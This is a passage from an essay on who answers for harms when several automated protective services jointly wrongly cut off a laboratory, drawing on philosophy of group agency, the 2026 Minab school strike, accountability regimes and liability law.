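Having contributed only a little to a harm is a weaker excuse than it seems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit held that each acts wrongly because each knows they are causing this agony together. The owner of one detector among 21 therefore cannot escape blame just by pointing out how little the detector's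 report mattered. Unlike the torturers, who know what their buttons do, the owner may not know that the other 20 detectors share the same mistake.

Individual negligence is probably to blame in the original laboratory case, since somebody should have checked for overlap. That explanation is much less convincing if all five organisations did the checks reasonably expected of them.

### The network as an agent

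If one company has the knowledge and another has the control, they might deserve blame as a group. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has some states that represent the world and others that motivate it, and it can process these states and act on them. Their simplest example is a small robot that detects fallen cylinders and sets them upright. A robot or a group can meet these conditions without being conscious.

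List and Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that a group's opinions are more than a summary of its members' opinions. The three officials who voted on separate conditions for a cut-off never voted on the final question, but suppose that the three members of a consortium do.

| Proposition | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory grows a listed pathogen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
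| Any laboratory that grows one is a threat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The laboratory is a threat | Yes | No | No | No |

Each member is consistent. B thinks some laboratories may grow the pathogen safely, and C thinks this one does not grow it. But most members accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion that follows from them.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that, on questions linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of opinions from the members, give the members equal weight, treat all the propositions alike and always return a complete and consistent set of judgements. To stay consistent, a group must relax one of the other conditions. It might vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, in which case the consortium would hold that the laboratory is a threat although two of its three members disagree. Or the members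 might notice the contradiction and agree which vote to overturn. In either case the group's view is no longer a simple summary of its members' views, and List and Pettit think that a group which reliably stays consistent like this has a mind of its own, in a modest sense.

To be fit for blame, a group must meet three further conditions. It must face a morally important choice, be able to understand the options and form moral judgements about them, and have enough control to choose between them.

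The loose network of rivals in the laboratory case meets the first condition. It may even be a very simple agent, since the published 84% represents the laboratory as dangerous and the standing rule cuts the laboratory off in response to that figure. But the network seems to fail the condition about judgement. Although the staff of each company can think about right and wrong, the five companies have no procedure for jointly considering the proposition "it would be wrong to close this account", accepting it and acting on it.

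It also lacks the right sort of control. List and Pettit compare a group to water boiling in a sealed flask. If the molecule that cracks the glass had not done so, another would have, so the boiling explains the break. A group can likewise control an outcome by ensuring that somebody brings it about, as a company does when it appoints a duty officer and a deputy. The standing rule ensures that somebody cuts the laboratory off, but the rivals have no arrangement that would make them stop when they should.

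A consortium could meet all three conditions if it had an assembly, its own staff, the right to inspect its members' sources and the power to change the formula. It could recognise its mistake, apologise, pay compensation and reform. Such a consortium would concentrate power over the shield, though less so if it judged only rules and never particular targets. In that case, it would be to blame for adopting a formula that assumed independence, even though it never considered the laboratory.

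List and Pettit hold that members of a group can be responsible for designing its procedures, endorsing its decisions or carrying them out, and that the group can be responsible as well. They include the group because blaming only individuals might leave too little blame for the harm done. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. If only individuals can be blamed, people also have an incentive to organise themselves so that serious harms result from a series of small lapses. This worry is fairly strong for a shield whose owners can choose how to divide up the work.

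Rivals who never formed a group may still be to blame for failing to form one. Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that strangers can be blamed for this. In one of her examples, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building, cannot agree how to free him and let him die. They may not be responsible for failing to carry out any particular rescue, since they had no way of choosing one, but they are responsible for not finding a way to choose. Five organisations that connect their systems and appoint nobody to check the combination are in a similar position, with much more time to act. Held's argument applies only when the need to organise is obvious to a reasonable person. It may not have been obvious before the first wrongful cut-off, but it would be afterwards.

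The software itself is another candidate. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List treats corporations and AI systems as parallel cases because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people. He tentatively argues that an AI system could be morally responsible if it met much the same conditions as a corporation, which do not include consciousness. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers build them to function as moral agents or someone else has accepted liability.

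A detector that outputs only a probability clearly fails List's conditions. The question is harder for a service built on a large language model, which can write a competent moral argument about a cut-off. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can be morally responsible because they are "non-voluntary actors" and cannot choose to act otherwise. That argument needs an account of how humans can choose otherwise and machines cannot, which is disputed. In practice, blaming a service would do little for the laboratory, because the service owns nothing and its principal could replace it the same day.

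### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi starts from harms that arise from interactions that are each morally neutral. He calls such results, whether good or bad, distributed moral actions. He proposes identifying the harm, then the network that caused it, and then treating every agent in the network that made a causal difference as fully responsible, whatever it intended. An agent can rebut this presumption. The process repeats until the network stops producing the harm.

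Floridi borrows from three fields. In law, strict liability makes people answer for some harms without proof of fault. In machine learning, engineers train neural networks by backpropagation, which measures the error in the output and passes corrections back through the connections. In logic, common knowledge means everybody knows the rule, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters because agents who expect to answer for the whole result have a reason to look at what their neighbours are doing.

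In the laboratory case, this would spread duties back through the network. Knowing it would be fully responsible for wrongful cut-offs, the DNA supplier would ask the combining organisation how it checks for shared sources. The combining organisation would then insist on seeing the data of the detection companies, which would in turn ask the people who compiled the list how they correct mistakes. No organisation would have to see the whole chain, because each would put pressure on the next. This is a promising answer to the problem of short accountability horizons that Cobbe and colleagues described.

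The comparison with backpropagation is loose, however. In a neural network, the correction to each connection depends on how much a small change there would have reduced the error, whereas Floridi gives full responsibility to everyone. A graded version would put most of the pressure on the list and the combining formula and very little on the cloud host. The network of causes, taken literally, even includes the laboratory, whose orders set off the detectors. The laboratory and many others could probably rebut the presumption, but they would do so by pointing to what they could have known and controlled, so those old conditions would still decide many of the hard cases.

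The most common objection is that the proposal leaves out blame. A company that hid the shared list would bear the same full responsibility as one that checked its sources every week. It would be odd to tell the laboratory, as the victim, that everybody was responsible but nobody had necessarily done anything wrong. Floridi can fairly reply that his proposal covers harms made up of neutral actions, and that hiding the list was not neutral, so ordinary blame also applies to that company. But then his view supplements the other views rather than competing with them. His "responsibility" is closer to a duty to prevent the harm from recurring than to blameworthiness.

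The duty might also drive organisations away. A small detection company may refuse to join a shield if joining makes it answer in full for the mistakes of four organisations it does not know. Some refusals would be useful, because they would come from companies that cannot check the other members. Others might leave the shield to a few firms large enough to bear the risk, making it less multipolar.

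### Doubts that anything is missing

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that moral responsibility takes several forms. We can ask whether an action reflects an agent's character, ask the agent for its reasons, or sanction it and demand that it change. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to continue when machines are involved, and that some of them can apply to the machines themselves. So the laboratory could demand reasons from the five organisations and insist that somebody correct or withdraw the detectors. Much of the disagreement is about whether withdrawing a detector counts as holding it responsible or is just repair work.

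In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and to explain why it would be bad. He considers the worries that gaps have harmful consequences and that they conflict with the ethics of war, and finds neither persuasive.

An invented comparison shows the appeal of this position. Suppose a shield with human deciders wrongly cuts off 100 laboratories a year, and somebody is to blame each time. An automatic shield wrongly cuts off 40, and often nobody is to blame. If the main point of blame is to prevent harm, the automatic shield is better because it wrongly cuts off 60 fewer laboratories a year. But that number of wrongful cutoffs could rise above 40 over time if having nobody to blame means that nobody looks for the causes.

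John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, important moral considerations conflict, and every option leaves a serious claim unmet. Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological burden. Each has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine might spare everyone that burden, provided that we accept the gap and do not look for a human to carry the guilt.

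This could apply to some protective actions. A shield might be able to contain a released pathogen only by cutting the power to a district with a hospital in it. People who had a claim to protection will die either way, so it has some appeal that no official would spend thirty years wondering whether they chose wrongly.

The laboratory case is different because a correct calculation would have left the laboratory alone, and getting the calculation right did not require sacrificing anything of comparable value. Setting the threshold at 80% was arguably a tragic choice, since any threshold harms some innocent laboratories or misses some weapons, but people made that choice, and using machines did not spare them from it. Danaher's argument therefore covers fewer cases than the owners of a shield might like, and they would have an obvious motive to describe ordinary mistakes as tragic choices.

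Danaher had himself described one drawback of having nobody to blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he noted that people who suffer harm want to find and punish a culprit. If a machine caused the harm and nobody is a suitable culprit, they may blame a scapegoat, as in a moral crumple zone, or lose confidence in the law.

Suppose the laboratory has received full compensation and no culprit exists. It may still want an official statement that it was never making a weapon, because customers will remember the accusation. It may also want an explanation of what went wrong, and for somebody to admit that they should have acted differently. An inspectorate can supply the statement and the explanation without blaming anyone, so Königs and Tigard are right that much of what victims need does not depend on finding a culprit. But if nobody should have acted differently, the admission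 would be false. Somebody could still accept responsibility without being at fault, but they would not be admitting that they should have acted differently.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The strike was part of an attack, not a defensive system's response to a threat, so the case is much stronger evidence about how institutions answer for a target chosen in error than about automated defence.

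The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding by military investigators that the United States was responsible. Defense Intelligence Agency data had still labelled the school a military target.

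According to US reporting relayed in September by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), American intelligence analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes the school as being on preselected lists of verified targets.

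The military planned strikes in the campaign with an AI platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

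AI's part in this strike is less clear. Maven worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but no published finding shows that a model put the school on the list. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

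The September reporting does describe overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

Individual blame may well be fitting here. Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The control condition was therefore met, at least formally. Whoever approved this target may not have known about the school, but the target was on a list drawn up beforehand, so planners probably had more time to check it than a Patriot crew has to judge an incoming missile. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take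 all feasible precautions. Any staff who relied on Maven to catch outdated data without finding out whether it could may have been negligent. Too little is public about what each person knew to say more.

The case for blaming the institution is stronger. The US military has a chain of command and procedures for forming and revising its judgements, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions far more easily than a network of rivals would. The government's records contained the fact that should have stopped the strike, even if nobody who approved it had seen them. Lawfare also blamed the Defense Department's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process used AI. If the 2019 records had belonged to a competitor of the strike's planners, it would have been much harder to say that anyone had failed to connect them.

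Some of what Floridi recommends has happened. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, and that it can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The parties have repaired parts of the network without any of them publicly accepting fault.

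The families have received much less. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once of a hit on the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. The government that carried out the strike also holds the findings, so the lack of an official explanation cannot be blamed on an unpredictable machine.

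## Appointing someone to answer without giving them command

Someone can explain the Minab strike to the families without first finding a culprit. Before anything goes wrong, a government could assign someone the job of giving such explanations. The people who set up protective AI services with no single decider could do the same.

Responsibility by role is a duty, attached to a position, to explain harm, repair it and accept sanction for it, whoever caused it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished it from causal responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he is responsible for his passengers' safety. When he gets drunk and loses the ship, he is also causally responsible for the loss. If a storm had sunk the ship instead, the storm would have caused the loss, but the captain would still have had to account for it.

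Captains also command their ships, but a role can carry responsibility without command. Under EU law, a company that sells a package holiday must answer for the hotel even if someone else runs it. The company cannot tell the hotel's cook what to do, but it chose the hotel and can stop using it.

The holder of such a role also differs from a scapegoat, whom people usually pick after the harm and treat as guilty so that they can stop investigating. The holder knows about the responsibility beforehand, need not be guilty of anything, and has the job of continuing to investigate.

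### Becoming responsible without being at fault

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener replied in 2022 that agreeing to be blamed cannot put a commander at fault if she was careful and the weapon still killed civilians. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it. Criminal law does sometimes punish people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma.

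Kiener thinks people can still make themselves answerable, which means taking on a duty to explain the harm, follow up with the victims and try to stop it happening again. He draws on David Owens's account of promising, in which someone who receives a promise gains a kind of control because they can insist on it or release the person who made it. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being *owed* an explanation and in deciding for themselves whether to let the matter drop. He limits the power to take on this duty to people who helped develop or use the system, because a total stranger who stepped forward to answer for the harm would seem absurd or insulting.

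Because volunteers may not come forward, Kiener allows organisations to make answerability a condition of certain posts. This is much easier to justify than compulsory blame, since the burden is lighter. He also includes a duty to apologise, though a blameless person could honestly say only "this should not have happened to you, and I will deal with it".

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues for a similar duty with an example from family life. When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, not just tell the child off as a stranger might. It is hard to say where the parents' influence ends and the child's own conduct begins. Goetze calls this moral entanglement and thinks software developers are in much the same position. They choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when the system is ready, so their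 choices help shape its behaviour even if they could not have predicted it.

On this view, the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. That seems plausible for parents but odd for employees, because an engineer who cares deeply about her detector would owe the laboratory more than a colleague who only wants to be paid.

Goetze also objects that duties imposed from above are arbitrary, because a professional code can name somebody without giving a reason for choosing that person. But entanglement alone picks out too many people. Kiener has since argued, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, all five organisations in the laboratory case may have reason to answer, and each can wait for the others. Somebody has to choose among them. The choice is less arbitrary if the person accepts the post in advance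 and has the powers it requires, and if the burden falls on those who gain from the system. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) recommends placing the burden on people who had some control beforehand and expected to benefit.

Kiener's point about blame still holds for someone appointed to answer for the services' actions. No statute can make a careful person blameworthy, so the appointee should be punished only for their own failures, such as ignoring a complaint or hiding a report.

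### Three existing schemes

Under Article 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, including who handles requests from the people whose data they process, and tell those people the essence of the agreement. Regardless of the agreement, a person may exercise their data rights against any one of the controllers.

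Suppose the faulty list in the laboratory case named one of the laboratory's microbiologists. If the five organisations were joint controllers, she could send her correction request to the cloud host, even if their agreement assigned corrections to a detection company. The laboratory could not make such a request, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Organisations that pass data along a chain, each for its own purposes, are usually separate controllers, so Article 26 might not apply. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly, however. In 2024 it held that IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, could be a joint controller because it had set the rules by which its members recorded people's consent, even if it had no direct access to the data. A consortium that writes a shield's standing rule could also be a joint controller.

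An earlier case concerned a company that had to answer for a system it did not run. In 2011 a German regulator ordered Wirtschaftsakademie, a training company, to close its Facebook page because nobody had told visitors that Facebook was collecting data about them with cookies. The company replied that it had no control over Facebook's cookies. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the company was still a joint controller because it had set up the page and chosen what kinds of audience statistics it wanted. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal. Wirtschaftsakademie could close its page but not change Facebook's code. Three months later, Facebook published terms in which it accepted primary responsibility for the statistics. German regulators thought the terms inadequate, but holding Wirtschaftsakademie responsible had at least put pressure on Facebook.

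The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime works inside a single firm. It began in banking in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, describes the procedure:

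- The regulators define senior functions, such as chief of finance or chief of operations, and list further responsibilities that a firm must assign to somebody, including its approach to outsourcing.
- The firm proposes a person for each function, and the regulators approve them.
- Each person has a written statement of what they are responsible for, and the firm keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together.
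- If something goes wrong in their area, they have to show what they did about it. They must have taken reasonable steps to control it, including when they delegated the work.

A 2013 Act would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps whenever their area broke the rules, but that provision never came into force. Instead, the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take those steps. Managers therefore have to answer for their area because of their role, but can be punished only if they were at fault.

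The regime can hold a manager responsible for problems that start at another company. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a separate company, Sabis, and many could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis adequately. He did not run Sabis, but he could have demanded better evidence that it was ready. This is a fairly good precedent for a DNA supplier that relies on other companies' reports, except that TSB and Sabis belonged to the same banking group.

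Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), addresses the supply chain for AI agents, which plan and act over several steps. It distinguishes the companies that develop models, provide platforms and tools, or build finished systems from the deployers that put those systems to work and from the end users. Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. IMDA advises them to divide duties among their own leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and to settle the rest with suppliers by contract. If a supplier will not disclose how its agent handles data or provide logs of its actions, the deployer should consider another supplier or give the agent less access. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department.

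The framework is guidance, not law. In the laboratory case, it would lead the DNA supplier and the cloud host each to put their own deployment in order, but neither would have to answer for the combination. The laboratory also has no clear place in the framework, because it neither deploys nor uses the shield, and the advice about giving people enough information to hold a deployer accountable concerns users.

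### Changes in conduct and in paperwork

The Senior Managers regime has produced the most evidence, but much of it comes from people with a reason to give favourable answers. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The PRA itself advised caution because it regulates the firms it surveyed. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample of 120 firms covered less than a tenth of the institutions concerned. That is a smaller problem than the firms' incentive to please their regulator, because 120 firms would otherwise be plenty.

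The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the range of staff surveyed was widening.

Consequences for individuals were rare. Over about four and a half years, when there were about 7,850 senior posts, firms notified the PRA 16 times of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. Firms cut bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the data did not show that the regime had added anything to older rules on pay. The low numbers could mean that managers behaved well or that firms did not report misconduct. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025)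 concludes that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little except as a signal.

In interviews reported by the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some interviewees described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their importance when the regime began.

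The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes that several of the statutory requirements are a burden without improving conduct. Complaints centred on the certificates that firms must renew every year for staff below the top level, which can mean thousands of assessments at a large firm. Several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government plans to remove certification from the statute but keep named senior managers. This evidence is not neutral, because many respondents would save money from the change and the government already wanted to halve the burden. Still, it suggests that a short list of named people is the part worth copying for a shield.

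There is no comparable evidence for Singapore's framework, which is less than a year old. The companies in its case studies describe their procedures but mostly do not measure results.

### A complaints office for the laboratory case

Suppose the five organisations had to fund an independent complaints office before they could connect their systems. The office must answer every complaint. It can suspend a protective action but cannot order one, and it recovers its costs from the operators. The day of the cut-off might then go as follows:

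- At 9 a.m. the combining service publishes 84%, and the supplier and the host cut the laboratory off. Their notice includes the office's address.
- At 10 a.m. the laboratory complains. It doesn't need to know which company made the mistake.
- The office asks both detection companies what their reports relied on, and both name the same list. This is a good reason to doubt the 84%, though it does not prove that the laboratory is harmless.
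- At 2 p.m. the office suspends the cut-off for 72 hours. The supplier resumes deliveries and the host reopens the account.
- Within the 72 hours, the combining organisation corrects its figure to 70%, so the standing rule no longer applies. The office explains the mistake to the laboratory and bills the operators.

The vaccine is saved if the batch can survive five hours without supplies or computing. Otherwise, the office can only explain the loss and help the laboratory recover its costs. Suspension is also useless once a shield has destroyed something. The standing rule would need to delay irreversible actions so that the office could intervene first, much as IMDA advises human approval before irreversible steps. Such a delay would not work for an interceptor that has only seconds to act.

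By the time the office considers a case, the shield has already acted or is about to. The action stops if the office suspends it and continues if the office does nothing. Because the office can bring about either result, it is a dictator at that point in Naumov and Tao's formal sense. It is also considering a particular laboratory, so leaving the cut-off in place becomes a decision, though the operators might say that the office is not a decider because it cannot order anything.

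The 72-hour limit helps only when the protective action can wait. If a weapon-maker needs another year, a three-day suspension just delays the action, and a court can decide whether to extend the suspension. If the weapon-maker needs two days, the suspension amounts to a refusal. The office is therefore a decider by default whenever its suspension can outlast the chance to act. There is still no decider when nobody complains and the office cannot review the action beforehand.

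Its power is still much narrower than a guardian's. Somebody who bribed the office could get a weapon-maker reconnected for three days but could not use the shield to cut off a rival. The office would also have to weigh helping harmless laboratories against reconnecting weapon-makers. Suppose the shield cuts off 100 laboratories a year, of which 20 are harmless. All 20 complain, and so do 40 of the 80 weapon-makers, because they have little to lose. If the office suspended the cutoff after every complaint, it would reconnect 40 weapon-makers along with the 20 harmless laboratories. If a quick check correctly clears 70% of the harmless laboratories and wrongly clears 10% of the weapon-makers who complain, the office reconnects 14 harmless laboratories and four weapon-makers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what four weapon-makers can do in three days.

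### Powers that keep the office from becoming a scapegoat

Five companies could easily shift their blame onto such an office. An office that must answer for systems it cannot inspect or change would be much like the powerless intermediary in Oexl and Grossman's experiment.

The office would also face uneven public pressure. Reconnecting a weapon-maker would be front-page news, while a batch of vaccine lost because a laboratory stayed cut off might get a paragraph. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. For the office's staff, the cautious course would be to leave almost every cut-off in place. Publishing the number of harmless laboratories the office failed to reconnect, alongside the number of weapon-makers it did reconnect, would make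 such overcaution harder to hide.

Cranefield and Oren also describe the remedies that people expect when a service fails them, which are correction of the error, compensation, sanctions and measures to prevent a repetition. An inspectorate or a court can handle the sanctions. For the rest, the office would need at least these powers:

- **To see the records.** Each operator must log what it received and what it passed on, and disclose its sources on request. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that without such records at every handoff between AI agents, a court has no basis for dividing fault between their makers. The office would have no basis for dividing its bills either.
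- **To bind every operator at once.** If the supplier resumes deliveries but the host keeps the account closed, the laboratory may still lose the batch.
- **To suspend a service as well as an action.** Otherwise, the office could reconnect one laboratory on Monday and watch the same list cut off another on Tuesday. The detector's owner would choose how to fix it, and the office would only keep its reports out of the calculation until then.
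- **To collect money before it has proved fault.** Operators could pay in advance according to how much they use the shield, and the office could adjust the shares after investigating. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already charges firms case fees whether or not the complaint succeeds.
- **To publish what it finds,** including when an operator withheld records or when the office had no chance to prevent the harm.

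Suspending a service is the most dangerous of these powers, because the shield could then miss real threats. An attacker might flood the office with complaints to get the best detector suspended. The office should therefore need stronger evidence to suspend a detector than to suspend a single cut-off, and a court should quickly review any detector's suspension.

With these powers, it is fair to punish the office for ignoring a complaint or for failing to suspend an action it had good reason to doubt, but not for a fault that an operator concealed. A statute could give the office its powers over domestic companies. Its powers over a foreign detection company would probably have to come from the contract the company signs on joining, and the other operators could agree to ignore reports from any company that refuses to sign.

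## Who is legally liable

Without a complaints office, the laboratory would have to sue, and it might not know whom. It has notices from the DNA supplier and the cloud host, but the mistake happened earlier in the chain. To win an ordinary negligence claim, it would have to show that a particular defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. Courts usually require proof that each of these is more likely than not. Suppose the laboratory could prove that exactly one of five companies caused the loss, but all five were equally likely to be responsible. The probability for each would be 20%, so the laboratory would lose all five claims.

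*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) expects similar trouble in any large network of AI agents and doubts that central oversight will always be possible. Srinivasan explains that existing legal categories don't help much. An employer is liable for what employees do at work, but that rule depends on somebody having authorised the job. Nobody may have authorised a combination of services that one of the services chose on its own a moment earlier. Rules about component parts likewise depend on a manufacturer having picked the parts in advance.

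In the laboratory case, causation is fairly easy to show because the cut-off needed both detectors' reports, but a duty of care is harder to show. A business can usually stop serving a customer if its contract allows that, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that only costs somebody money. It helps the laboratory's claim that the ruined vaccine is physical property, although the supplier and the host could reply that they only stopped helping to make it. If the supplier had promised compensation, as in an earlier version of the case, the laboratory could sue on the contract instead.

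### Several wrongdoers and one loss

Suppose the laboratory overcomes these obstacles and a court finds all five organisations careless. The loss is 10 million. The court puts 40% of the fault on the combining organisation, 25% on each detection company, and 5% each on the DNA supplier and the cloud host. The combining organisation is bankrupt and has no insurance.

If each company owes only its own share, the laboratory collects 6 million and bears the other 4 million. Under joint and several liability, which courts have long applied when several wrongdoers cause a single loss, the laboratory can collect the full 10 million from any one of them. It would probably choose the cloud host, which has the most money. The host can then recover 2.5 million from each detection company and 0.5 million from the supplier, so it ends up paying 4.5 million for 5% of the fault. Some legal systems would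 instead spread the missing 4 million over the solvent companies in proportion to their fault. The detection companies would pay about 4.17 million each, and the supplier and the host about 0.83 million each.

Many US states have restricted joint and several liability because of results like the host's. Texas, for example, generally applies it only to defendants with more than half the fault. None of the five companies has that much, so in Texas the laboratory would again recover only 6 million. Splitting a task among more companies therefore makes the victim more likely to bear the cost if one goes bankrupt.

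These rules assume that the court knows who contributed. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third, Summers, and shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun the shot came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one of them could prove that he had not caused the injury. This rule, called alternative liability, would apply to a different version of the laboratory case, in which one report is enough for a cut-off, both detection companies carelessly send false reports, and the combining service uses one of them without recording which. If one detection company is bankrupt, the other pays 10 million, although there is a 50% chance that its report had no effect.

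That seems tolerable with two suspects who were both careless, but less so with two hundred. About that many companies had made DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later and could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took. The court clarified in 1988 that no maker has to cover another's share. So if many companies sold the same faulty detector and a bankrupt one had 40% of the market, the laboratory would collect at most 6 million.

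| Rule | What the court must find | Laboratory receives | Who bears the bankrupt company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | Each company's share of the fault | 6 million | The laboratory |
| Joint and several liability | Several wrongdoers caused one loss | 10 million | The solvent companies |
| Alternative liability | All the suspects were careless, and one of them caused the loss | 10 million | The other suspect |
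| Market-share liability | The products are interchangeable, and the defendants sold a substantial share | 6 million | The laboratory |

American courts have rarely extended market-share liability beyond DES, because few products are as uniform as DES. Detectors with different owners might qualify if they all ran on the same language model, but the laboratory might then do better to sue the model's developer.

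### Software under European product liability

Under product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) applies this rule to software. The victim must still prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, but covers software that a company writes for its own use.

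The directive also makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that it allowed into its product, along with the component's maker. A component can be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. If the combining service is the product, the detectors are probably components, since it has nothing to combine without them. Everyone liable for the same damage is jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what they owe the victim. The list may fall outside these rules because, under the directive's preamble, information is not a product.

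A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product, so the detection companies could argue in their defence that their reports did no harm until the formula counted the same evidence twice. The combining organisation could reply that judges must also consider how a product will foreseeably interact with others connected to it, and that a detector is itself defective if it shares a hidden source with the detector it is usually paired with.

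The rules on evidence would do the most to help victims prove their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

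The laboratory cannot recover the value of its vaccine under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill because the vaccine never arrived might have a claim, but would have to prove a long chain of causes.

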